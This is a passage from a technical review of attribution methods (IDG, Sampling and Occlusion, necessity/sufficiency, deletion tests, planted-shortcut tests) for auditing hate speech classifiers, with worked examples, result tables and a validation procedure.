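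Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, measure what a combination adds by subtracting the importance of each part alone from the importance of the whole phrase. In f, the slur alone scores 4, "wrong" alone scores 0 and the two together score 1, so the combination adds −3. In g it adds 0. Their example is "not interesting" in a film review. Occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score because the phrase becomes less negative without it, and Shapley values split the phrase's negative score between the two words. Neither method shows that "interesting" is positive by itself and that "not" reverses it.

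### Groups taken from a parse tree

In 2021, Sikdar and colleagues introduced Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG), which extends IG from single words to groups of words. Ballestero Ribó's master's thesis at the University of Barcelona, *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients* (2025), explains the method and applies it to a hate speech classifier.

The method addresses what he calls the feature group attribution problem. The task is to assign each group of features a number for its importance, given an input, a baseline, a classifier and a list of meaningful groups. The list is necessary because the eight words of the example sentence form 255 possible groups, most of them meaningless, such as "is people". IDG takes its groups from a constituency parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested grammatical phrases. For the example sentence, a parser would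 typically return "gay people", "call gay people [slur]", "is wrong to call gay people [slur]" and the full sentence, among others.

Eight axioms describe a good solution. Here are the first four, of which the last three come from the theory of cooperative games:

- No group has negative importance.
- The empty group has an importance of 0.
- A group is at least as important as any group inside it.
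- Two groups that don't overlap are at least as important together as the sum of their separate values.

The other four adapt IG's axioms of Sensitivity (a), Sensitivity (b), Symmetry and Implementation Invariance to groups.

To score a group S, IDG follows the usual straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. At each point it takes the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the output F changes if only the inputs in S move:

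IDG(S) = ∫₀¹ ∇F(x′ + α(x − x′)) · z / ‖z‖ dα

The vector z equals x − x′ for the inputs in S and 0 everywhere else, and dividing by its length ‖z‖ leaves only its direction. IDG then drops the sign and divides by the total over all groups on the list to get the group's dividend. A group's importance is the sum of its own dividend and the dividends of all listed groups inside it, so the whole sentence always scores 1. Ballestero Ribó restores the sign of IDG(S) in diagrams to show whether a phrase supports the predicted label or counts against it.

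Writing out the product in the formula gives a simpler expression:

IDG(S) = (sum of the IG scores in S) / ‖z‖

IDG therefore uses nothing about the classifier beyond its IG scores. Suppose each word lies at a distance of 1 from the baseline. Then for f, IDG is −1.5 for "wrong", 2.5 for the slur and 1/√2 = 0.71 for the pair. The dividends are 0.32, 0.53 and 0.15, and the importance values are 0.32, 0.53 and 1. Since g has the same IG scores, it gets the same values, although its words don't interact. An auditor can't use IDG to tell whether a classifier has learned that "wrong" changes the meaning of a slur.

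The fourth axiom also rules out a combined value below the sum of the parts, although in counter-speech one phrase cancels another. Ballestero Ribó states that IDG satisfies all eight axioms, but it violates Sensitivity (b), which requires that adding an input the classifier ignores leaves a group's importance unchanged. If the classifier reacts to the slur and ignores "gay", and the list contains each word and the pair, the slur scores 0.59 and the pair scores 1. His proof does not account for z getting longer when a word joins the group, or for the larger group adding its own dividend. A phrase containing an identity term can therefore outrank the slur inside it even if the classifier ignores the term.

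For his experiment, Ballestero Ribó used HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Three people labelled each post and highlighted the words that led to their decision. He kept 13,749 posts with a majority label of hateful or normal and fine-tuned BERT, which labelled 90.3% of the test posts correctly. He then compared IDG's word scores with those of IG and SHAP, using only posts the model had classified correctly.

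He measured plausibility by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the words annotators highlighted have the highest attributions. To measure faithfulness, he removed all words scoring above a threshold (comprehensiveness) or kept only those words (sufficiency), varying the threshold from 0 to 1. A larger area under the comprehensiveness curve or above the sufficiency curve indicates a more faithful explanation.

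| Scores | Plausibility | Comprehensiveness area | Area above rationale sufficiency curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDG, words | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| IG, words | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| SHAP, words | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| IDG, phrases | – | 0.13 | 0.72 |

IDG's word scores were the most plausible and the least faithful. However, the faithfulness areas partly measure how concentrated the scores are. Each post's scores were scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1. If ten words share the total equally, each has 0.1, so a threshold above 0.1 removes nothing and the comprehensiveness area cannot exceed 0.1. If one word has the entire score, it is removed at every threshold. This may be why SHAP scored best on faithfulness.

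For phrases, he tested each level of the parse tree separately and averaged the results, giving less weight to levels that few posts reach or where phrases are long. Because the areas were higher for phrase scores than for IDG's word scores, he concludes that phrase scores better capture the model's dependencies. But deleting a phrase usually removes more text than deleting a word, and he didn't test phrase scores from any other method. He could easily have compared them with the sum of the IG scores in each phrase.

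One of his examples has the form "My [slur] is so cutie". IDG marked "cutie" as evidence of hate but the phrase "is so cutie" as evidence against it. By the formula above, this means only that the negative IG scores for "is" and "so" outweighed the positive one for "cutie", not that IDG discovered an interaction between the words.

### Sampling new contexts

Sampling and Occlusion, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, runs the classifier on new text. To score a phrase, it keeps the phrase and replaces the words around it with words from a language model. It records the classifier's raw score, blanks out the phrase with padding tokens, and records the score again. The average difference over many sampled contexts is the phrase's importance:

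φ(p) = (1/K) × Σₖ [F(context k with p) − F(context k with p blanked out)]

Jin and colleagues used K = 20 samples and replaced ten neighbouring words. Scoring each phrase takes 40 runs of the classifier, so scoring just the eight individual words of the example sentence takes 320.

The method can distinguish the two invented classifiers. Suppose that one in ten sampled contexts for the slur contains "wrong", and one in ten sampled contexts for "wrong" contains the slur. In f, the slur then scores 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.7 and "wrong" scores −0.3. The phrase "is wrong to call gay people [slur]" scores 1, which is 2.4 less than the sum of the two words' scores. In g, the words score 2.5 and −1.5, and the phrase scores 1, which equals their sum. A phrase score clearly below the sum is evidence that the slur affects the classifier's output differently in this phrase.

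The slur's score of 3.7 measures its effect in typical surroundings. In the original sentence, removing the slur lowers the logit by only 1. Jin and colleagues call this property context independence, and they want it because they must separate a phrase's own contribution from its neighbours' before they can measure what the combination adds. They acknowledge that it makes their scores closer to a global explanation of the model than to an explanation of one prediction.

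They tested the method on film reviews by correlating its word scores with a linear model's coefficients and its phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings. For BERT, the correlations were 0.63 for words and 0.66 for phrases. GradSHAP, which combines IG with SHAP, reached 0.51 and 0.60, and plain occlusion reached 0.22 and 0.41. On an older recurrent network, the method's lead over GradSHAP shrank to about 0.02 on both measures. The tests favour the new method, because a linear model's coefficients also average over contexts, and agreement with human ratings measures plausibility. Neither test measures whether the scores are faithful to BERT.

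In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied Sampling and Occlusion to a BERT classifier trained on posts from Gab and averaged each word's score over the test posts. The twenty highest-scoring words included slurs, but also "jews", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim". The classifier flagged a New York Times sentence that used "black" descriptively in a statement about ethnic hatred among Africans. The researchers then used the scores as a penalty during training.

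Their list also contains "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous", which have nothing to do with hate. These words start with the same two letters as the slur at the top of the list, so the tokenizer may split some of them in a way that leaves them sharing a piece with the slur. Kennedy and colleagues don't discuss this. If this splitting is the cause, the classifier is reacting to a fragment of a word, and sampling new surroundings can't fix that because the fragment stays in place.

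The choice of language model affects the scores too. Jin and colleagues trained theirs on the same texts as the classifier. If most comments containing "gay" in that collection are abusive, many of the sampled contexts for the word will be too. An auditor would then learn little about how the word affects the classifier's output in harmless comments.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, deal with this problem by filling the gaps with neutral text. They also replace the single score with two, because "this word is important" can mean two things. A word has high necessity if changing it would usually change the prediction. It has high sufficiency if the prediction usually stays the same as long as the word remains. In "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should find "women" fairly necessary,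 since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not find "women" sufficient, since mentioning women is harmless. (This sufficiency is a different measure from rationale sufficiency, where lower is better.)

The method explains only comments that the classifier has flagged. It works as follows for a comment of n words:

1. Mask many random sets of words. Fill each gap with one to seven words from a version of the language model GPT-2 that has been fine-tuned on 130,430 neutral comments.
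2. For a word's necessity, take the versions in which that word was replaced. Find the share that are no longer flagged, giving a version with k replaced words a weight of 1/k.
3. For its sufficiency, take the versions in which that word was kept and others were replaced. Find the share that are still flagged, with a weight of 1/(n − k), and subtract the classifier's baseline prediction.

The weights divide the credit for a change among all the replaced words or all the remaining ones. Neutral filler matters most for sufficiency, because a model trained on all comments might complete "Muslims" with something hateful, and a good classifier would then flag the result because of the filler.

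Suppose a comment consists of [slur A] and [slur B], either of which is enough for a flag, and the filler is always harmless. Replacing only [slur A] leaves the flag in place, and replacing both removes it. If both versions occur equally often, the necessity of [slur A] is

(1 × 0 + ½ × 1) / (1 + ½) = 1/3

Its sufficiency is 1, because the comment stays flagged when only [slur B] is replaced and the baseline prediction is 0. [slur B] gets the same two scores. Occlusion gives both slurs 0 and IG gives both 0.5, so only necessity and sufficiency together show that either slur can trigger the flag alone and that neither is required. The necessity score of 1/3 depends on the weighting and on the length of the comment. Adding one harmless word raises it to 5/14, or 0.36, if every possible set of replaced words occurs equally often.

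Balkır and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers on each of three collections, one to detect hate speech and one to detect abuse in general. Two of the collections came from Twitter (Founta and Davidson) and one from Reddit (Vidgen). The test sentences came from HateCheck, a suite of short constructed examples such as "I hate [IDENTITY]". Balkır and colleagues computed the scores of "women" and "Muslims" in explicitly hateful sentences, then checked how often each classifier flagged two kinds of sentence that are not hate speech. In the table, the figure for women comes before the one for Muslims.

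| Classifier | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged | Abuse of individuals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.29 / 0.81 | 2% / 78% | 15% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.34 / 0.82 | 2% / 78% | 72% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 / 0.91 | 0.21 / 0.74 | 2% / 78% | 18% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 31% / 22% | 28% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.71 / 0.88 | 36% / 82% | 0% |
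| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.88 | 42% / 96% | 61% |

When an identity term has a high sufficiency score, the classifier also tends to flag harmless sentences that mention it, such as "I live with two [IDENTITY]". The Founta hate classifier flagged 78% of these sentences when they named Muslims and 2% when they named women, and its sufficiency scores were also higher for Muslims than for women. The two results are closely connected because the tests are nearly the same. Both surround an identity term with harmless text and check whether the classifier flags it.

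Low necessity should point to the opposite fault, in which the classifier reacts to hostile language regardless of its target and flags sentences like "You make me sick" as hate speech. The classifiers with the lowest and highest necessity fit this pattern. The Founta abuse classifier has the lowest average necessity and flagged 72% of abuse aimed at individuals, while the Vidgen hate classifier has the highest and flagged none. The pattern is less consistent between these extremes. The two abuse classifiers trained on Davidson and Vidgen have almost identical necessity scores, but one flagged 28% of these sentences and the other 61%. Flagging them is correct for a classifier meant to detect abuse, but it is an error if a platform uses that classifier to enforce a rule against hate speech.

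SHAP gave "Muslims" similar scores in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, even though their false alarm rates were 78% and 22%. The sufficiency scores, 0.82 and 0.41, better reflect this gap.

The method is slow and misses the effects of some words. Generating the 66,120 altered versions of its 120 test sentences took about six hours. Balkır and colleagues also tried plain [MASK] tokens as a faster alternative. Sufficiency hardly changed, but the necessity of "women" in the Founta abuse classifier fell from 0.54 to 0.19, so necessity scores from the two variants aren't comparable. And because the method counts flags and disregards the size of the logit, it misses words that lower the logit without removing the flag. If the threshold is a logit of 0.5, f flags "It is wrong to call gay people [slur]" with or without "wrong". Only versions that also replace the slur lose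 the flag, so "wrong" gets about the same necessity as a word that has no effect on f, such as "people", although "wrong" lowers the logit by 3.

### Abuse without an abusive word

The sentence "Gay people should stay away from my children" has no obvious word for a word-scoring method to highlight. Even if a classifier flags it for the right reason, the method has to assign the score to words like "gay", "away" and "children", which may look like evidence of a shortcut. "Gay people" should have high necessity here, because the same sentence about stray dogs is not hate speech. Sufficiency is the more useful check, since "gay people" should not trigger a flag in neutral text.

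Some implicit abuse spans more than one sentence. Kennedy and colleagues describe a post that reports the criticism Donald Trump received for insulting Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds that he was telling the truth. The post is hostile because its second sentence endorses the insult reported in the first. No phrase from a single sentence's parse tree contains both parts, and a classifier needs background knowledge to connect them.

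Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined attributions for toxic comments that a classifier missed. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments and tested it on 4,000. It labelled 94% correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have reached 92%, because only 316 of the test comments were toxic. The classifier missed 120 of those (38%), which Dhara and Sheth describe as indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. They report that SHAP tended to concentrate its scores on explicit insults and charged words, whereas IG spread them over more of the comment. They describe IG's attributions on the missed comments as "weak and diffuse".

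The evidence for this description is thin. Dhara and Sheth compared selected cases and didn't count how many of the 120 comments showed the pattern. They print SHAP scores for one correctly flagged comment and one false alarm, and IG scores for one comment that the classifier correctly left unflagged. They print no scores for a comment that the classifier missed. They also didn't measure faithfulness, and they list this as a limitation. Without that measurement, their view that IG captures long-range context better than SHAP is speculation, because noise would also spread scores over many words.

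Weak attributions on missed comments may also follow from completeness. If the classifier gives a hostile comment about the same logit as the baseline, the IG scores must sum to nearly 0, whatever the reason for the miss. The classifier may have detected nothing hostile, so all the scores are small. Or "stay away" may have raised the logit and "my children" lowered it, so large positive and negative scores offset each other. An auditor can distinguish these cases by checking the signed scores for the toxic logit and then rewriting the comment, for example with an explicit insult in place of "should stay away from my children". If the logit jumps, the classifier can detect hostility towards the group but depends on explicit wording.

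## Testing whether word scores reflect what the model uses

When an attribution spreads its scores over many words, the classifier may be using context or the scores may be noise, and the scores alone don't show which. Researchers mainly test attributions by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the prediction changes, or by training a classifier to rely on a chosen word and checking whether the attribution method identifies that word. On BERT, the method that does best can differ between the two kinds of test.

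### What a deletion test assumes

Comprehensiveness and rationale sufficiency both require running the model on a text with words missing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) traces such tests to an assumption described by Jacovi and Goldberg, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest.

Words often don't contribute to the score independently. Suppose a comment contains two slurs, either of which is enough for the maximum score of 1, and an attribution picks out [slur A]. Removing [slur A] leaves the score at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0 and the attribution fails that test. Keeping only [slur A] also leaves the score at 1, so rationale sufficiency is 0, which is a perfect result.

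*Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) warns that removing words may also change the prediction simply because a text with gaps is unusual, even if the missing words were unimportant. With hate speech, the change in length alone could affect the score. Toxic comments in Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia collection tended to be short, so a classifier trained on it may have learned to give short texts higher scores. Cutting a long abusive comment down to three words could then keep the score high whichever three words remain.

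Replacing words instead of deleting them preserves the text's length but favours words that are far in meaning from the replacement token. When the test replaces words with [MASK], this gives an advantage to Sequential IG and to IG with a [MASK] baseline, which use the same token.

The results also depend on how many words are removed. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that DeYoung and colleagues set this number separately for each dataset, so results from different datasets can't be compared. DeYoung and colleagues also offer an average over several cut-offs, which avoids depending on a single number, but the altered texts are still odd.

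Prompted language models add two more problems, according to *From Plausible to Actionable*. The model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, and a strange-looking input may make it refuse to answer. If a moderation model refuses to judge a garbled comment, the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no" is no longer a very meaningful measure.

The way the tester alters the text can change the result. *ICE* (2026) compared deletion with a second kind of alteration on seven language models. Deletion made attributions look more faithful on short film reviews but, for most models, less faithful on long ones. The paper measures faithfulness by a win rate, where 50% is break-even. With deletion, attributions scored below 50% in 18 of 56 English set-ups. Most of these failures involved gradients, which gave the highest scores to grammatical words at the start of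 a sentence and missed the words that mattered for the task.

One remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report by the company Guide Labs on its own model, sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when someone alters the input, and the model's training must have included inputs altered in that way. Plain gradients can fail the first condition because they measure the effect of tiny changes, and removing a word is a larger one. Deletion fails the second unless the training texts included gaps. Guide Labs trained its model on texts with anything from none to all of the tokens masked, so a text made up entirely of [MASK] tokens resembles its training data. A developer could also mask random words while fine-tuning a hate speech classifier, but this produces a different classifier, and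 explanations of it may not apply to one already in use.

### Controlling how many words remain

Some tests avoid a sharp cut-off by removing words at random, with probabilities taken from the attribution scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a fault in two such tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Zhao and Shan had proposed in 2024. Each word's score, between 0 and 1, is the probability of keeping the word in Soft-NS and of removing it in Soft-NC. Both tests replace the embedding vector of each removed word with zeros and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change, relative to the change when all the vectors are zero.

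A method whose scores are higher overall therefore keeps more words in the keep test. On IMDb film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and IG kept 18. Random scores also beat IG, by 0.132 to 0.089, probably because of the extra words, since random scores contain no information about the model.

Huang and Chan solve this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. Suppose four words have scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.29. With α = ½, the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the average rises to 0.45. The ranking stays the same, but the keep test now retains 1.8 words on average instead of 1.16. Two methods with the same π retain the same number of words on average. Huang and Chan run both tests at 19 values of π, from 0.05 to 0.95, and report the area under the resulting curve.

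They compared eight attribution methods and random scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three classification datasets and two text generation datasets. Once the amount of retained text was equal, IG beat random scores on the keep test, averaging 0.504 against 0.427 on one model and 0.458 against 0.365 on the other. It did worse on the removal test, where it beat random scores on one model (0.864 against 0.779) and tied with them on the other (0.499 each). On SST2, random scores beat IG on the removal test for both models.

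Most methods did better than random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need a lot of context to do the task or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. The second possibility should worry an auditor, who usually reads only the top few words.

The comparison doesn't test IG at its best, because Huang and Chan used only 16 steps, and Llama and Mistral models can need hundreds. They also introduce their own method, Grad-ELLM, which had the best average on the removal test for both models but not on the keep test. Their correction makes comparisons between methods fairer but doesn't make the altered texts more realistic, and they acknowledge that zeroed embedding vectors may still differ from natural text.

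### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoid altered texts by training a model so that they know in advance which words it relies on. Their protocol, which they revised in 2022, has six steps:

1. Choose a shortcut. In the simplest version, a new token, #0 or #1, determines the label.
2. Take a real dataset and add synthetic examples. To make one, pick a text, insert the token at a random position and set the label that the token prescribes, whatever the text says. Also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
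3. Train one model on the original data and another of the same architecture on the mixed data. They should do about equally well on the original test set.
4. Run both models on the synthetic test set. The one trained on mixed data should get nearly every label right, and the other should do no better than chance.
5. Compute word scores for the model that learned the shortcut, using every method under test.
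6. Check whether the planted tokens come first. Precision is the share of the top places that they occupy, counting one place for a one-token shortcut and two for a two-token shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to read, on average, to find them all.

The fourth step justifies treating the planted tokens as the right answer. Every BERT model trained on mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the synthetic test texts correctly, while the models trained on original data labelled 50% correctly. The rest of the text therefore doesn't help predict these labels, and a model that is almost always right must be using the planted tokens. The planted shortcuts lowered BERT's accuracy on the original toxicity test set by only 0.2 percentage points on average, so a developer who looked at ordinary accuracy would hardly have noticed them.

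Bastings and colleagues also planted two kinds of two-token shortcut. In the first, called token in context, #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token is present. In the second, called ordered pair, #0 and #1 both appear and the first one determines the label. The researchers put one of the tokens by itself into some ordinary texts without changing the label, to train the model to use both.

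Accuracy on the synthetic test set doesn't prove that the model needs both tokens, though. In the token-in-context version, every synthetic test text contains the second token, so a model that ignored it could still get every label right. A repeat of the experiment should include test texts that contain only one of the two tokens.

### Results on toxic comments

Bastings and colleagues ran their experiments on BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in sequence. They used two collections of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. Besides gradient methods, they tested LIME, which masks random sets of words, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. The table gives precision on the Wikipedia comments. IG used 100 steps, and LIME used 3,000 altered texts. IG's mask baseline is [MASK] for BERT and the unknown-word token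 for the LSTM.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| IG on logit, zeros | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| IG on logit, mask | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
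| IG on probability, mask | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The gradient's L2 norm, the length of a token's gradient vector, found nearly every planted token in BERT but did worst on the LSTM. IG was perfect on the LSTM's one-token shortcut, but on BERT it put the planted token first in at most 69% of comments. Even 27% is well above chance, since random scores had a precision of 3% in the LSTM experiment.

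A method's success at finding one token is also weak evidence that it can find two. LIME found the single token in BERT every time, but its precision dropped to 0.59 when a second token had to be present.

Mean ranks make some of these results look better and others worse. In the LSTM, the gradient norm put the single planted token first in only 37% of comments, but the token's mean rank was 2, so an auditor who read the top few words would usually have seen it. In BERT, IG with [MASK] had a mean rank of 4 for the single token and 63 for the token in context. Together with the precision of 0.50, the mean rank of 63 suggests that IG often found one of the two tokens and placed the other far down the list.

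With a baseline of zeros, IG had exactly the same precision as gradient times input on BERT for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made no difference. This fits the failure that layer normalization causes when IG's path starts from zeros just before the normalization layer.

The choice of output mattered more than the number of steps. With the [MASK] baseline, switching from the logit to the probability lowered IG's precision on the single token from 0.69 to 0.27, and using 1,000 steps raised it only to 0.28.

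IG may do poorly on BERT partly because some of the planted tokens mark a comment as non-toxic. If the classifier already rates a text of [MASK] tokens as non-toxic, its output barely changes between that baseline and such a comment. The scores then have to sum to nearly 0, so the planted token tends to get a small score, especially on the probability scale. Bastings and colleagues don't report results for the two labels separately, so this is a guess. Whether it is right would matter to an auditor, who mostly wants to find words that push comments towards a flag.

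### Why the two kinds of test disagree

IG can look much better in deletion studies. *DMDIntel* (2026) found that masking the words IG scored highest in HateXplain posts caused large drops in accuracy, because IG picked out explicit target terms. The paper, which proposes a rival method, adds that IG often concentrated on a few toxic keywords and missed words whose importance depended on context. It studied large language models, so the contrast with Bastings and colleagues' results on BERT may partly reflect the different models, but the two kinds of test also measure different things.

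Suppose the logit is

f(s, b, w) = 4s + b − 3w

where s stands for a slur, b for a mild insult and w for the word "wrong", and a comment contains all three. Its logit is 2. IG gives the words 4, 1 and −3. The gradient norm ignores signs and gives them 4, 1 and 3. Now remove the two highest-scored words. IG's choice is the slur and the mild insult, and the logit falls by 5, to −3. The gradient norm's choice is the slur and "wrong", and the logit falls by only 1. IG wins easily, although the gradient norm correctly ranks the words by how strongly the classifier reacts to them.

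A planted shortcut removes this penalty. The planted token largely decides the label, so a method only has to find the token that most affects the model's output, in either direction. Positive and negative numbers can't cancel in a norm, so they can't hide that token. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the same BERT gradients with their signs instead of taking the norm, precision on the single token fell from 0.99 to 0.41.

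Bastings and colleagues suggest an explanation for why the norm fails on the LSTM, though they didn't test it. BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, may make BERT's gradients less noisy.

An auditor working with BERT can add the gradient norm to IG with little extra compute, since it takes one gradient calculation per comment. Rotating the embedding space doesn't change the length of a gradient, so the gradient norm avoids one flaw of the norm of IG's scores. It can suggest which words to examine, but it has no sign, so the auditor still needs signed scores or a word swap to tell whether a word raises or lowers the model's hate speech score.

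### How planted tokens differ from real bias

The tokens #0 and #1 are new to the model's vocabulary, so they have no meaning from earlier training and no related words. BERT's earlier training, by contrast, included "gay" in many contexts. The planted tokens also predict the label perfectly, while about six in ten of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" were toxic. The shortcut is very common too, appearing in a sixth of all training texts, because the synthetic examples made each dataset 20% larger.

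Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more realistic shortcut in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by replacing actors' names in film reviews so that one actor appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones. About 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name. In the test reviews, swapping in the "negative" actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and swapping in the "positive" actor lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%.

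When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review in which the name conflicted with the text. Rarer and less reliable shortcuts can also affect a classifier. When an actor's name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and only 80% of those reviews had the matching label, accuracy on conflicting reviews still fell by 4 percentage points. By comparison, "gay" appeared in 0.5% of the Wikipedia comments.

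Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could be used to distinguish a shortcut name from an ordinary one. They made two versions of 1,000 positive reviews, one with the "negative" actor's name inserted and one with a random name, and compared the names' absolute scores. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than IG at every frequency they tried. Their own method, which traces the contributions of the attention heads that push the model towards a label, also did better than IG at every frequency. They didn't test the gradient norm, which had performed best on BERT.

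A weak shortcut also has no obvious correct rank. If "gay" adds only a little to the logit of a comment full of insults, a faithful method should not rank it first. Comparing the word's scores between two conditions, as Eshuijs and colleagues do, avoids this problem better than checking whether the word ranks at the top.

Bastings and colleagues report a single training run for each model, so their figures don't show how much precision would vary with another random start. Their texts are in English, and their shortcuts all consist of one or two visible tokens. A method that finds the token #1 may still fail on a classifier that reacts to dialect or to the length of a comment.

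Most of the evidence on larger and newer models comes from deletion tests, such as those in *ICE* and those by Huang and Chan. *Jacobian Scopes* also reports poor results for IG, but it uses a baseline of zeros and takes the length of the score vector as the word's score.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which token to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tests whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

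To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time for one of the shortcuts, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for all of them. They then compared the models' attribution maps, using an index of visual similarity. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are IG's results for the hospital tag:

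| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model, image with tag, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model, image with tag, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Spurious and normal models compared on images without the tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The second row shows that IG can give false alarms. On the dog photographs, IG's map resembled the tag almost as closely when the model didn't rely on it (0.77) as when it did (0.79). A high score on a suspicious feature is therefore weak evidence unless one knows how the method scores that feature on a model without the fault. Sensitivity (b) doesn't prevent this, because a normal model may react slightly to a tag that rarely changes its prediction.

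Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on images without the tag and concluded that the methods don't reveal an unknown shortcut. For IG, the figures support this only indirectly. A similarity of 0.35 is weak on their scale, so the two models' maps did differ. But a difference doesn't show what is wrong, and an auditor usually has one model and no normal version to compare it with. The blurred background was harder to detect, and all the attribution methods did poorly on it even when the researchers knew it was there.

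They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, no type of explanation led participants to clearly reject the spurious models, whose median rating was 3 with any explanation and 4 without one. With the warning, participants clearly rejected these models only when the explanation measured the model's reliance on a concept that the user names, which had a median rating of 2. The median rating with attribution maps stayed at 3. The study used SmoothGrad maps, which average gradients over noisy copies of the image, so it didn't test IG directly.

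A reply from the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a way to compare different types of explanation methods on this task. Both papers compare spurious models with normal ones, which again requires a normal model.

These results come from images, but text attributions can also raise false alarms, even though a list of ten words is easier to inspect than a blurry map and an auditor would find "Muslim" at the top odd without being warned. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines how attribution methods themselves favour certain words and positions. It tests them in a controlled setting where BERT and ModernBERT, a newer variant, should not have learned to associate particular words or positions with a class. If a method still favours the first word of every text there, that preference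 can't be evidence about the classifier.

For visible shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions for the class that the suspected feature predicts, on inputs that contain the feature. In an audit, this means computing attributions for the toxic logit on comments that contain the identity term. IG scores only the words in a comment, so if no comment in the sample contains the word "Roma", the attributions can't reveal a shortcut based on it.

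### Validating a method on the model at hand

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out a general guarantee, and the planted-token results change with the model, the output and the baseline. *ICE* accordingly advises practitioners to verify faithfulness on their own configuration. This takes modest compute for a classifier the size of BERT, since all of Bastings and colleagues' experiments took 35 hours on Google's TPU chips. The procedure below combines their protocol with checks from Adebayo and colleagues and from Eshuijs and colleagues. To follow it, the auditor needs the training data or similar data.

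1. Write down the settings of each method before starting, including the baseline, the output and how it turns a vector into a word score. Add random scores as a control.
2. Choose two words to plant, one new to the vocabulary and one ordinary and harmless, such as an uncommon first name. For each, prepare a strong version, in which the word always comes with the label "toxic", and a weak version modelled on "gay" in the Wikipedia data, in which it appears in 0.5% of comments and six in ten of those are toxic.
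3. Train a copy of the classifier on each version and one on the unmodified data, with the same architecture and training settings as the deployed model. Use at least three random starts for each.
4. Insert the planted word into comments that a copy doesn't flag, and count how many it now flags. For the strong version, look for more than 85% in the copy with the shortcut and less than 10% in the clean copy. For the weak version, record the average change in the logit. If the copy hasn't learned the shortcut, there is nothing for an attribution method to find.
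5. Compute word scores for the toxic logit on the same comments in the copies with and without the shortcut.
6. For the strong version, calculate precision and mean rank. For the weak version, check how well the planted word's scores separate the two copies. A high score in the clean copy is a false alarm.
7. Repeat the test with a pair of words, one of which cancels the effect of the other, as "wrong" should with a slur in counter-speech. Include comments that contain only one of them.
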